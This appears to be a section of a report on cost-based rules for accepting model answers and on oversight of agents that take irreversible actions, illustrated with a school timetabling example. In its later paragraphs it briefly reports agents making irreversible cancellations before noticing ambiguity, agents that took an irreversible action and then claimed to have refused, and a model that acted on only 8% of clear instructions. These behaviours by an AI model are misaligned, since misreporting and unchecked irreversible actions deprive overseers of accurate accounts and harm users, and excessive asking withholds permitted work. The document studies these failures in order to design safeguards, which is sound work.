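A user can combine these considerations by comparing expected costs. Let $q$ be the chance that the plurality answer is right, $L$ the cost of using a wrong answer, $A$ the cost of abstaining, $c$ the cost of further analysis, and $g$ the net gain in accuracy from that analysis, which is Ma and Zhang's $\Delta A$ for problems of this kind. The expected costs are:

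- Accept the answer: $(1-q)L$
- Analyse further, then accept the result: $c+(1-q-g)L$
- Abstain: $A$

Suppose a wrong timetable costs a school \$1,000, making one by hand costs \$200, and a round of review by models costs \$10. Accepting the model's timetable is then cheaper than abstaining and making one by hand only if the model's has more than an 80% chance of being right. The accuracies below are invented, but a school could estimate its own from old timetabling problems with known answers.

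| Agreement | Right before review | Right after review | Accept | Analyse | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 95.5% | **\$50** | \$55 | \$200 |
| Medium | 60% | 85% | \$400 | **\$160** | \$200 |
| Low | 10% | 25% | \$900 | \$760 | **\$200** |

The school should accept answers with high agreement, analyse those with medium agreement further, and make the timetable by hand when agreement is low. Further analysis more than doubles the accuracy of low-agreement answers, but the result is still usually wrong.

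The school can do better by deciding again after the review. Suppose the reviewers become unanimous on three quarters of the medium problems and are right on 95% of those, but on only 55% of the rest. If the school accepts the unanimous answers and makes the other timetables by hand, its average cost falls from \$160 to \$97.50.

Further analysis is worth its cost if $gL$ is greater than $c$, so the formulas also give the most a school should pay for a method. A method that corrects a net 2.6 errors per 100 problems, as Ma and Zhang's programs did with the six-vote rule, would be worth up to \$26 a problem.

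The rule works only if $q$ is measured on similar problems rather than inferred from agreement. GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA, for example, were wrong 48% of the time. At that error rate, accepting one would cost the school \$480 on average, so it should make the timetable by hand or find a check that doesn't depend on agreement.

### Actions that cannot be undone

All of this assumes the user can compare answers before the model acts on any of them. But an agent may send a message, cancel a booking or delete a file while it works. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a user can read and discard a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's early action may limit every later attempt to repair the damage.

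The decision rule also requires higher accuracy when errors cost more. If a wrong action costs \$100,000 and asking a person costs \$200, an agent should act alone only when it is more than 99.8% likely to be right. It would take almost 1,500 matching samples to show with 95% confidence that a model gives the same answer at least 99.8% of the time, and that answer could still be wrong.

Running the whole agent several times works when its tools only read information. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 200 HotpotQA questions with tools for searching and reading documents. A vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. When all three runs agreed, which happened on 54% to 62% of the questions for three of the models, those models were 87% to 88% accurate. Gemini 3 Pro was only 73% accurate when its runs agreed. Abstaining when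 runs disagreed was thus more useful than voting for most of the models, though it left many questions unanswered.

The same approach would be dangerous with a live booking system. Three runs could make three bookings, and the second run would start from a database that the first had changed, so the runs would no longer be independent. Each run would need its own copy of the system, or would have to stop after writing a plan.

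Agreement between complete runs can also mislead. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that failed every attempt at 31 of 50 airline service tasks. Its actions were about as consistent on those tasks as on the ones it sometimes solved, because it often repeated the same failing plan.

An agent can instead compare several possible actions before taking each one. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that carry out tasks on websites. At every step, GPT-OSS-120B proposed five next actions, and the program executed one of them. The program chose the action either by vote or with an arbiter, which is another call to the same model that reads the proposals and picks one.

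| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| Vote among five | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| Arbiter only when votes split | 47.9% | 32.0% |

More votes didn't help much. With 20 proposals, voting succeeded on 43.0% of WebArena-Lite tasks and only 15.1% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The researchers suspect that differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

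The arbiter helped when the proposals disagreed but hurt when they agreed. Runs in which it overrode a strong consensus at least once succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the others. Some of this gap may arise because difficult tasks take more steps, which gives the arbiter more chances to intervene. The last row of the table also somewhat overstates performance, because Lee and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the same tasks. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the success rate on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%, still higher than when the arbiter was used at every step.

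These agents always executed one of the proposals, even when all five differed. For an action that can't be undone, the program also needs the option to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent must ask a person if its chance of success is too low, the cost exceeds a limit, or the action is irreversible. The last condition applies however confident the agent is, so it also covers irreversible actions on which every sample makes the same mistake.

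The program around the agent should enforce such a rule, because agents often recognise a problem too late. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could refer to more than one record. In 63% of the runs where Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other matching record only afterwards. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

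Asking about everything isn't a good solution either. In the test of ambiguous requests, Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of the clear instructions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a more selective system that checks proposed actions, such as bookings and cancellations, against the organisation's policy before they are carried out, and has the agent propose again if a check fails. A school could let an agent draft and compare any number of timetables, and require a teacher's approval only before the agent emails one to parents.
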